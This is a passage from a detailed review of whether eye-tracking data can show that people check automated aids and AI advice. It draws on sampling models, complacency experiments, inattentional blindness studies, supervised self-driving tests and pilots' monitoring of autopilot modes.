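A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in agreement, and one of 0.37 for about 14%. The correlations for trust are too close to zero to be evidence of a relationship. The calculations also treat the trials as independent, although each person contributed about five to each column, so the results are less certain than they would be with 347 independent trials.

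Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of reliance here, because a participant who solved an easy puzzle alone would match a perfect AI on every square without using it.

The comparison between the groups is harder to reconcile with the idea that dwell share measures reliance. Participants with the perfect AI matched its suggestion on 98% of squares and rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7, while those with the worst AI matched its suggestion on 55% and rated their trust at 2.3. Yet the dwell share of the suggestion did not differ significantly between the groups, and even in the last part of the trial it was only 18% for the perfect AI and 14% for the worst.

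The participants' accounts help explain this. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said they had completed the task themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. People can therefore look at a suggestion either to check it or to copy it, and may spend about the same time looking in both cases.

This also explains why the results seem to conflict. Participants in the driving study looked at the automation to catch its mistakes, so they looked less when they trusted it more. In the cube task, participants had to look at the suggestion to use it, so more reliance went with slightly more looking.

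In a follow-up, *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) used gaze to predict reliance by the halfway point of a task, and their method also worked for new users. A prediction at that stage could be useful because the person still has time to check.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their model in *RelEYEance* around verification. They tracked people's eyes during a monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms and people had to balance deciding quickly against checking each alarm. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over- and under-reliance. In a second user study, the model reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people were working.

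This approach probably suits alarms particularly well, because an alarm directs attention to a specific place, and people who aren't checking the alarm may have little other reason to look there.

Sun and colleagues obtained much weaker predictions in their fact-checking task. They trained seven algorithms on gaze data and tested each on people left out of its training data. Most predicted whether a participant's answer was right with about 79% accuracy. Participants were right about 79% of the time, so always predicting a right answer would do equally well without gaze data. The researchers nevertheless took the result as a sign that gaze carries robust information about whether an answer is right.

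The AUC is a better score for this purpose. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The algorithms scored between 0.49 and 0.62.

The trials with incorrect advice give the most direct evidence about reliance. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in those trials was the one the AI had recommended, making it a commission error. The algorithms trained on those trials to predict wrong answers scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so gaze in this task barely helped to identify who would follow bad advice. Those trials contained only about 39 errors before exclusions, and more data may allow better predictions.

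### Trust, workload and interest

Even a strong correlation between gaze and reliance might come from something other than checking, most obviously workload. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people steered a target by hand while an imperfect automated system helped them with a separate monitoring task. When the steering became harder, they made fewer fixations on the monitoring task and also trusted the automation less. A researcher who applied the driving study's rule that fewer looks mean more trust would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

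The difficulty of the decision also affects how much people look at the AI's output. In the cube task, the dwell share of the AI's suggestion was 17% for the harder view and 13% for the easier one, although people's agreement with the AI did not differ significantly overall. If an AI tends to give advice on harder cases, longer looks at its output may only reflect the difficulty of those cases.

Interest can produce the same pattern. People tend to look longer at things they like and at the option they end up choosing. Cao and Huang suggest that looking at the AI's suggestion makes people prefer it more, which leads to more looking and then to agreement. If so, a long look is part of being persuaded, and the person may never have compared the suggestion with the picture.

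Sun and colleagues avoid several of these problems by comparing correct and incorrect advice matched in length and format. The two versions differed mainly in whether the advice fitted the facts, so participants couldn't tell them apart just by trusting AI in general or being interested in the topic. To respond differently to the two, at least some participants must have compared the advice with the evidence or with what they already knew.

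Participants also reported slightly less mental effort with correct advice than with incorrect advice, 3.2 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale. This is consistent with the argument, because they could hardly have found the incorrect advice more demanding without noticing some conflict. The comparison is between averages, so it can show that a group did some checking, but not who checked or in which trials.

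## The case that gaze must be judged against how much checking is needed

Even a perfect record of who checked an aid, and when, wouldn't show whether they checked enough. Moray and Inagaki made this argument about complacency in 2000. Researchers had usually inferred complacency from missed failures, but even people who divide their attention in the best possible way will miss some. Suppose an operator watches four displays, each look takes half a second, and each fault shows on one display for one second. Checking all four takes two seconds. The operator will see a fault if it begins while she is looking at that display or up to a second before, which covers 1.5 of every 2 seconds. She catches 75% of the faults, and no other order of looking would catch more.

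The air traffic controllers who missed a conflict when their aid was imperfect may have been in the same position. A researcher would need to know the best possible rate of looking, and show that the controllers fell below it, to call them complacent. Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds, because calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes this objection.

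### Senders's dials

In the 1960s, John Senders proposed a way to calculate how often an observer needs to look at an instrument. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering that reconstructing a changing signal requires at least 2*W* measurements a second. *W* is the signal's bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest component in cycles a second. An instrument with a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles a second therefore needs 0.1 looks a second, or one every 10 seconds. If the observer can also see how fast the pointer is moving, *W* looks a second are enough, which for this instrument is one every 20 seconds.

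In his first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second rose with bandwidth (*W*) at a slope of 2.44, fairly close to the theory. With six dials and five new participants, the slope was only 0.61.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos. The results were very close to those of Senders, with about 0.20 + 0.60*W* looks a second at each dial. Converted into the time between looks, that line gives the following:

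| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Look needed every | People looked about every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 16.7 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.05 | 10 s | 4.3 s |
| 0.20 | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 0.48 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |

People looked at the slow dials more often than the theory requires and at the fast ones less often. Senders thought people might have forgotten what the slow dials showed and looked again.

The slope was 1.00*W* when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen but only 0.44*W* when the fastest dials were in the corners, apparently because people avoided the longer eye movements.

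People also responded to the pointers' position and speed. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and a fast-moving pointer drew their eyes even on a dial that was usually slow. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people noticed movement in peripheral vision and then looked directly. This would explain why their students, who had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, behaved so much like Senders's participants, who had trained for at least 10 hours.

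The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They did worst on the slowest dial, at 31%, although they looked at it nearly four times as often as the theory requires. The 2*W* rate is for reconstructing a signal's path afterwards, so it isn't necessarily the right standard for an operator who has to respond as soon as the signal crosses a line.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

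These results also cast doubt on the older view of Fitts and colleagues that the instruments pilots looked at most were the most important. Moray later suggested that those instruments might simply have had pointers that moved faster. The film can't be used to settle the question because nobody recorded what the instruments showed.

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003, has separate terms for these influences. Salience is how much an area stands out from its background. Effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and corresponds to bandwidth in Senders's work. Value is how important those events are, or how costly it would be to miss them. The model combines them in a weighted sum:

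P = s·S − f·F + x·X + v·V

S, F, X and V are the area's scores for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the lowercase letters are weights. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. Dividing each area's sum by the total for all areas is a simple way to predict its share of dwell time.

Suppose a researcher sets every weight to 1 and scores a doctor's screen like this:

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Sum | Predicted dwell share | Share from expectancy and value alone |
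|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 25% |
| X-ray | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Patient's notes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 17% | 25% |

The last column is closer to a standard for good checking, because a bright colour or an awkward layout doesn't change how much the doctor needs to know. By that standard, she would look too little at the notes and too much at the AI's diagnosis. Moving the notes closer or making the diagnosis less conspicuous would help.

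*A Methodical Approach for Developing Valid Human Performance Models of Flight Deck* (2011) describes how NASA built SEEV into a computer simulation of pilots, where it determines what the simulated pilot attends to. The paper calls the model extensively validated, and Eisma and colleagues also cite support from experiments on pilots and drivers. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a version of SEEV extended to predict noticing, using missed events instead of gaze. They gathered 25 studies of pilots who failed to notice unexpected, safety-critical events and compared the miss rates with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.73, so the model accounted for about half of the variation. This is good evidence that the four factors matter for noticing, but a model that predicts misses well can still be wrong about how long pilots look at each instrument.

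The four terms are also hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues note that a high-bandwidth dial moves faster, which makes it more salient, and that people may assume it is more important. A researcher who chooses the scores after seeing the gaze data could fit almost any pattern, so researchers need to set the scores and weights beforehand.

### When a check is worth its cost

Senders's rule doesn't include how serious it is to miss an event. Carbonell, another researcher of the 1960s, included this in a model that Eisma and colleagues describe. In the model, each instrument has a risk that depends on how serious it would be for its pointer to cross a limit and how likely that is. The likelihood grows with the time since the last look. Looking at one instrument leaves the others unchecked for longer, so the best policy is always to look at the one with the highest risk.

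An AI's advice on a case usually comes once, and the choice is whether to check it at all. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *c* the cost of a check, including the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. If a check always finds an error, it is worth making when

p × L > c

If following wrong advice means a loss of 100 and each check a loss of 1, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 1%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, accepting its advice unchecked leads to an average loss of 2, so the person should check. At 0.5%, the average loss is 0.5, and checking would waste effort. Someone who never looks at the raw data behind an AI with the lower error rate isn't complacent, even though they will follow its advice every time it is wrong.

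Real checks miss errors, and sometimes they lead people to reject good advice. If a check finds a share *d* of errors and wrongly rejects a share *r* of correct advice, at a cost of *K* each time, it is worth making when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × r × K

The threshold then rises, as these examples show, again with a loss of 100 and a checking cost of 1:

| Quality of the check | Check when the error rate is above |
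|---|---|
| Finds every error | 1.0% |
| Finds 80% of errors | 1.25% |
| Finds 80% of errors, and rejects 5% of correct advice at a cost of 10 each | 1.9% |
| Finds 40% of errors | 2.5% |

At an error rate of 2%, a specialist who finds 80% of errors should check, but a junior doctor who finds 40% should not. If gaze data showed the junior doctor accepting the advice without looking, the fault might lie with her training or with the hospital that assigned her to check. Telling her to look more often would do little good.

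People can also choose how long to check. Suppose five seconds on an X-ray reveal 60% of the aid's errors and another five reveal a further 20%. Count each missed error as a loss of 100 and each five seconds of checking as a loss of 0.5. If the aid has a 2% error rate, the first five seconds prevent an average loss of 1.2 and the next five prevent 0.4, so the doctor should stop after five. At a 5% error rate, the next five seconds prevent an average loss of 1.0, so the doctor should keep checking. The right dwell time therefore depends on the aid's reliability as well as on the image. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) modelled how people search for information and similarly found that it makes sense to adapt the strategy to how reliable the information is.

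### Testing for complacency in a flight simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson tested in 2004 whether people who seemed complacent were looking too little. They used an eye tracker while repeating a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman and colleagues had inferred complacency from missed automation failures. Twenty-four people simultaneously steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges. Sixteen times in each 10-minute block, a gauge showed an abnormal value. The automation normally corrected it, and when it didn't, the participant had 10 seconds to notice.

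For one group of six participants, the automation corrected 87.5% of the malfunctions in all 12 blocks. For another group it corrected 56.25%, and for the remaining two it alternated between these levels. The group whose automation was always highly reliable detected the smallest share of failures. It did worse than the alternating groups even in blocks with the same reliability, so the rarity of failures can't fully explain its lower detection rate.

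The gaze data supported part of the usual account. The group with constantly high reliability left longer gaps between looks at the gauges, and across all participants longer gaps went with fewer detections (correlation −0.57). But the gaps grew only during the first three blocks, then shrank towards those of the other groups, which is the opposite of what one would expect if long experience of a reliable system makes people complacent. These participants also didn't report more trust in the automation, though with six people per group the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

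Bagheri and Jamieson recognised that they still needed an optimal rate for comparison. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and calculated which had the lowest. Under this model, the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability. The group with constantly high reliability had monitored less efficiently than the others but improved over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency.

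The improvement counts against the idea that complacency builds up with experience. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, yet here the gap narrowed with practice alone. But if complacency just means checking less than the situation warrants, the group may have been complacent at first and then corrected itself.

The answer also depends on how the researcher defines the optimum. Participants had to correct two malfunctions per block with the more reliable automation and seven with the less reliable one. Under the simple cost rule, the group with the more reliable automation had less to gain from each look at the gauges and could reasonably have left longer gaps between looks, but those gaps were a mistake under a model with the same optimum for everyone.

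### When nobody knows the optimal rate

Researchers can disagree about the right amount of checking even for four gauges, and it is much harder to determine for an X-ray or an AI-written answer. A still image has no bandwidth because it doesn't change, and a page of text may contain twenty claims that differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm they could do.

Users rarely know the error rate either. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving 100 right answers in a row, so a user who has checked 100 answers and found no errors still can't be sure that the rate is below the 1% threshold in the example. That would take about 300 error-free answers. People who stop checking also stop learning how reliable the AI is, unless they discover its mistakes some other way. Checking more than the cost rule recommends can therefore be sensible early on, to learn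 the error rate.

How much checking an aid needs depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as how often it makes them. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives people a reason to look at the raw data and a miss doesn't, so two aids with the same error rate may call for quite different amounts of unprompted looking.

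Researchers can still test relative predictions without knowing the optimal rate. Other things being equal, people who divide their attention sensibly should look at the raw data more when the aid is less reliable, when a mistake would have worse consequences, or when looking takes less effort. The simulation in which people looked more at 50% reliable automation than at 95% reliable automation fits the first prediction. Eisma and colleagues describe experiments by Fleetwood that are relevant to the other two. He varied the points participants earned for detecting events on different dials and, separately, made them wait before they could see a new dial. Both changes affected how long they looked, although each experiment had only five participants.

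A relative test can show that people check a less reliable AI more, but not that they check enough. Someone who checks 10% of a poor AI's answers and 5% of a good one's is right to check the poor AI more, but may still be checking far too few answers from both.

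## The case that looking does not show processing

Anyone who counts a look at the raw data as a check assumes that people take in what they look at. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter gave the best-known version of this assumption in 1980, in a theory of reading. Their eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. They also made an immediacy assumption, that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they reach it. If both are true, the time a reader spends looking at a word measures how long it took to understand.

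Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes as they read passages of about 150 words, and found that readers spent longer on words that were rare or had more syllables. Some of the extra time on longer words may have had little to do with understanding, because those words are also wider and often take two fixations however familiar they are. Readers also sometimes look at words without processing them. Most people have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they took in none of it, although their eyes kept moving along the lines.

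The assumption that people process what they look at fits reading better than monitoring. Nearly every fixation on a text brings new words, and a reader who stops processing them soon stops following the text. Someone watching a gauge mostly sees the same value she saw a few seconds ago, so she can keep glancing at it out of habit without processing it, and nothing goes wrong until the value changes. Verification also involves comparing two things, and a person can usually look at only one of them at a time. A doctor looking at an X-ray may be examining the lung, recalling what the AI said about it, or thinking about her next patient.

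Where people look matches what they are thinking about more closely when their hands are busy. People making tea look at the tap while filling the kettle and at the spout while pouring, and almost all of their fixations are relevant to the task. A person supervising an automated aid has idle hands most of the time, so her eyes are freer to wander or follow a routine.

### Attention and memory can part from the eyes

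Covert attention is attention to a place one isn't looking at. Michael Posner demonstrated it in experiments around 1980. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while an arrow pointed to the side where a light would probably appear. They pressed a key when they saw the light. They were faster when the arrow had pointed to the correct side and slower when it had pointed to the wrong one, although their eyes had not moved.

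In everyday viewing, gaze and attention usually separate only briefly, because attention normally shifts to the next place just before the eyes jump there. A researcher who wants to know which of two large panels someone attended to over the past ten seconds can therefore treat gaze and attention as the same with little error. The separation is a bigger problem when the researcher uses a single short fixation to decide whether someone checked a required item.

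Memory retrieval is harder to infer from gaze, as Anderson, Bothell and Douglass showed in *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes* (2004). Participants learned facts that linked people to locations, such as that a lawyer is in a park, and later took a recognition test. Some people and locations appeared in more facts than others, and a fact is harder to retrieve when its person or location appears in many others.

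Participants looked longer and more often when there were more facts about the lawyer or the park. But extra facts about either one had the same effect on looks at "lawyer" as on looks at "park", and the order in which participants looked at the words made no difference. If the eyes stayed on the item a person was retrieving facts about, extra facts about an item should mainly have lengthened looks at that item. Total looking time reflected how hard the retrieval was, but eye position didn't show which item was being retrieved.

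A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis also has to recall what fluid looks like on an X-ray and what else could cause a similar shadow. Her longest look may fall wherever her eyes happen to be while she is remembering.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In 2013 Drew, Vo and Wolfe tested whether it affects experts doing their own work. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. Each radiologist searched five scans, and the last contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule.

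Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice the gorilla. The eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. A researcher who equated looking with checking would have recorded that the 12 had inspected that part of the lung and found nothing odd.

The 12 radiologists may well have inspected the gorilla's location for nodules. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task, where it was largely irrelevant to the comparison. Professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen interpreted this as a probable sign of expertise, because the analysts filtered out what didn't help them match the prints. The radiologists could likewise have searched that area competently for nodules and still missed the gorilla. Their misses do show,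 however, that a fixation doesn't prove someone noticed everything there.

### When automation reduces attention as well as looking

In many experiments on complacency, the automated gauges and the manual steering task are in different parts of the screen, so people could miss the automation's failures because their eyes are on the steering. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this explanation in 1997 by placing the automated display on top of the manual task, so nobody had to look away from one to see the other. People still monitored the automation poorly.

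Moving the eyes between displays therefore can't be the whole problem. The result is weaker evidence about fixations, because a person steering with the gauges overlaid may look near a faulty gauge without looking at it. Overlaying displays also adds clutter, so the fair comparison is with people who monitor the same overlaid display without automation.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. On their account, people who rely on an aid may look at the raw data less, or keep looking but give it less attention. An eye tracker can detect the first change but may miss the second.

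Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the loss of attention could build up. Each time the aid is right, people trust it more and put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, they have even less reason to check next time. Failures have the opposite effect, and in an experiment with 88 engineering students they had a stronger effect than good experience. But people using a very reliable aid seldom get this correction, because the aid seldom fails.

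### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who had to supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track. After the car had followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, that vehicle swerved to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car about three seconds away. In two of the three experiments, with 76 drivers in total, the test car did not brake, so the driver had to act.

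Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. All 76 had been told to supervise the car and received reminders when they looked away too long, and 60 had also learned in training that the system did not detect objects on the road. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 reminded only to watch the road.

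Victor and colleagues report that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. They used video to classify each glance as towards the road ahead or away from it, which is a fairly coarse measure. In the first of the two experiments, the five drivers who crashed looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the second, 38% of the 16 who crashed looked away during that time, compared with 7% of the 44 who didn't crash. Gaze therefore gave some indication of who would crash, although many of the drivers who crashed didn't look away in those last seconds.

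The object had also been briefly visible in a curve 14 seconds earlier. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed it then, although their eyes were on the road ahead. Some may have looked at it without seeing it, as the radiologists did with the gorilla, but others may have been looking at a different part of the road.

Most of the drivers' explanations were about what they expected the car to do. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. Eleven of the 16 in the later experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and two of the five in the earlier one said they had decided not to intervene. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted that the car would avoid the object.

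This differs from inattentional blindness because the person has processed the raw data but hasn't used them to overrule the aid. A driver can see a garbage bag and still let the car deal with it. A doctor may notice that the X-ray doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis and assume that the AI has detected something she can't.

The crash rate itself may not apply to real roads. The drivers were all Volvo employees on a closed track with two test leaders in the car, and some who crashed said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

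A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers in this mode began to brake or steer later than in manual driving and came closer to a collision. The time until they first looked at a hazard differed clearly for only one event, and the researchers suspected this difference was due to chance. Someone with only that gaze measure could have concluded that automation made almost no difference.

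### Does it help to know what to compare?

People who check an AI's advice usually know better what to look for than the radiologists did with the gorilla. If the AI reports fluid around the left lung, the doctor knows where to look and what would count against the diagnosis. She is also unlikely to filter out the relevant part of the image as a distraction. Defenders of gaze measures can therefore argue that experiments with unexpected objects exaggerate how often people look at evidence without processing it.

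The argument is much weaker for omission errors, because a tumour that the aid doesn't report may be as unexpected to the doctor as the gorilla was. Irrelevance doesn't explain every miss either. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five radiology papers whose unexpected objects included findings that mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass. People even miss things they are searching for, such as a plainly visible T when their task is to find Ts.

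The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues is a closer test, because the participants knew exactly what to compare. The 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Forty-two of them had an aid that diagnosed each fault. They had trained for four and a half hours, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and they should check its diagnoses. Participants could confirm most faults from two to four readings, each hidden until they clicked on it.

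The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one. Eighteen of the 42 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. Clicking to open a reading doesn't prove that someone looked at it, but people presumably look at most of the readings they open.

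People who know what to compare can thus still look at the readings without processing them, though knowing may make this less likely. Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with the same kind of task. Most participants who followed a wrong diagnosis in those experiments had skipped some of the necessary readings, and only a minority of those who checked them all were misled.

The other part of the reply is that longer or repeated looks can separate real processing from a passing glance. The same experiment offers some support for this. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had in earlier trials, while those who accepted it spent about as long as usual.

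But the extra time probably came after they had noticed that something didn't fit. While the aid was right, the two groups spent the same time per reading, so those times could not have identified who would later be misled. This limits what duration can show about how people check a reliable aid, because most of its advice is right, and attentive and inattentive checks of right advice look much alike. Comparing right and wrong advice, as Sun and colleagues did in their fact-checking task, is more informative, but the researcher has to know which advice is wrong.

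The 11 participants who opened everything may instead have understood that the readings contradicted the aid and trusted the aid anyway, like some of the drivers. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each participant's final decision and asked what the readings had shown. Participants who had opened all the readings but couldn't report the contradiction had apparently looked without taking it in, while those who could report it and had still followed the aid had discounted it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that both of these, as well as incomplete checking, can lead to commission errors.

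Questions like these can separate cases that look identical in a gaze recording. They work best the first time they are asked, because participants who expect them will probably read more carefully. Without them, even long looks and repeated comparisons are weak evidence that a particular person took in a given reading.

### Checks that leave no fixation

The opposite error is to record that someone didn't check because they never fixated the raw data. Posner's participants detected the light without looking at it, and a pilot can do the same when a warning light changes colour.

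Eye movements are less predictable when people check from memory. When people recall something they saw on a screen, their eyes often return to where it was, even if that place is now blank. A doctor recalling an X-ray she studied earlier may therefore glance back at it, and the tracker will record a fixation on the raw data even though she takes in nothing new. She may also recall it without moving her eyes, since shifting covert attention to the place seems to be enough to affect what people remember.

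These two errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose people verify an AI's advice in 60 of 100 trials, but in 15 of those they do it from memory or peripheral vision, without fixating the raw data. In 15 of the other 40 trials, they fixate the data without processing them. A researcher who counts the trials with a fixation gets the correct total of 60 but misclassifies 30 trials.

The count can also change when the amount of checking doesn't. If a new layout puts the raw data close enough to the advice for people to read it from the corner of the eye, the checks without a fixation might rise from 15 to 25. The count would then fall to 50, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the layout had made people check less.

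## Whether gaze predicts errors and agrees with other evidence of checking

Researchers need other evidence of who checked to find out how often gaze recordings misclassify checks. Such evidence can also test the three views. If looking at the raw data is checking, people who look should catch most of an aid's errors. If people often look without processing, many of their errors should come after they have looked at the information that contradicted the aid. If people adjust their checking to what the aid requires, they should look more after they see it fail.

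### What recall, planted errors and thinking aloud can confirm

Recall can show whether a person took in what they looked at. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) describes an experiment in which Diez and colleagues interrupted five airline pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well. They remembered the autopilot's settings much less well, and often knew that some setting was active but not which one. Their fixations tended to be 200 to 300 milliseconds longer on items they recalled correctly, which suggests that longer fixations go with more processing, though the sample was very small.

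Someone who answers wrongly may still have compared the value with the aid's output, found that the two matched, and forgotten the number seconds later. People can also answer correctly by guessing. If a gauge reads normal nine times out of ten, someone who never looks at it and always answers "normal" will be right 90% of the time.

Planting an error in the aid's output tests whether a person's checking works when the aid is wrong. The result is weaker evidence of how they checked, since someone can reject wrong advice out of general distrust, or accept it after trying to verify it. Planted errors also make people suspicious. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with the simulated life-support system, half of the 88 students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who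 had not seen it fail before. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly (97% compared with 92%), and they kept checking more even as their trust slowly recovered.

The extra checking fits the view that people adjust to what they know about an aid. It also means that researchers can use only the first planted error to test how people normally behave. A warning can change behaviour too. In another experiment that Sarter describes, airline crews looked mainly at their flight and navigation displays until the experimenters told them that a malfunction was coming. They then looked mainly at the display for the aircraft's systems.

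Having people think aloud as they work (concurrent think-aloud) can reveal why they looked at something, which neither recall nor error detection can do. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, suggest asking pilots to tell the other pilot or the evaluator what they are aware of and why they are acting, ideally as part of their normal duties. But talking can change where people look. A doctor who has to justify accepting an AI's diagnosis may go back to the X-ray to find something to say, and will probably take longer over the case. People also seldom mention checks they make out of habit, so silence about a check does not necessarily mean they skipped it.

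In the gaze-cued retrospective version, the researcher waits until the task is over, replays the recording with a dot showing where the person looked, and asks what they were thinking. This avoids disturbing how the person looks during the task, but the replay also shows them what to explain. If the dot rests on the X-ray for three seconds, they might naturally answer "I was checking the lung" whether or not it is true, so the account will tend to agree with the gaze data. Asking for an account before the replay gives more independent evidence, although people will have forgotten more of the details.

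### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

An airliner's autopilot can follow different rules, called modes, for climbing, descending and holding speed, and small labels on the main flight display name the modes in use. Pilots need to know the mode because the same setting can mean different things in different modes. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. Its pilots apparently entered "–33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode this meant 3,300 feet a minute.

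Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied how pilots monitor these labels and published the full results in 2007. Mumaw's talk *What's it doing now?* (2000) had outlined the method. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards they took a test on how the automation works.

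Sarter reported that the pilots spent only 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels, with glances averaging 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 for other parts of the same display. Over an hour, 2.5% is 90 seconds, enough for about 225 such glances, or one every 16 seconds. In a similar simulation by Björklund and colleagues, with 12 pilots, the mode changed about 35 times per hour-long flight. If the pilots in the two experiments behaved alike, they made more than enough glances to catch every change.

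Björklund and colleagues nevertheless found that pilots never visually verified 40% of the mode changes. They looked within 10 seconds after 47% of them and between 10 and 20 seconds after the other 13%. Total looking time can therefore seem adequate even when many looks come at the wrong moments. Pilots verified the changes they had triggered themselves, which were more than half of the total, about as often as the automatic ones, even though they might have felt no need to confirm their own.

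Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that 30 to 40% of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box briefly appears around the new label. Pilots may miss some of these changes even when they look at the label. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had the simulator display a false mode label three times, once during the climb and twice during the descent. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was inappropriate for that point in the flight.

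This is good evidence that a fixation on the label doesn't show that a pilot has checked it, though it may overstate how poorly the pilots checked. The false labels didn't affect how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who glanced at the label, saw that altitude and speed were correct, and carried on had verified what mattered most at that moment. Some pilots may also have been puzzled without showing it.

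Another event in the same study did have consequences. The pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, which put the autopilot into a mode in which it would not begin the descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label and done nothing. If we assume that the four who acted had also looked, the results are as follows:

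| | Restored the right mode | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the mode label | 4 | 9 |
| Did not look | 0 | 7 |

None of the pilots who failed to look restored the mode, and only 4 of the 13 who looked did. Here too, a missing fixation seems more informative than a fixation. Even that is uncertain with so few pilots, because if looking made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all four who restored the mode were among the 13 who looked.

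Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain it. Some may have read the label correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Such pilots would have passed a recall test and had no reason to discount other information in favour of the automation. No measure of looking or memory would have revealed that they lacked the knowledge to recognise a problem.

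### Memories of evidence that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see.

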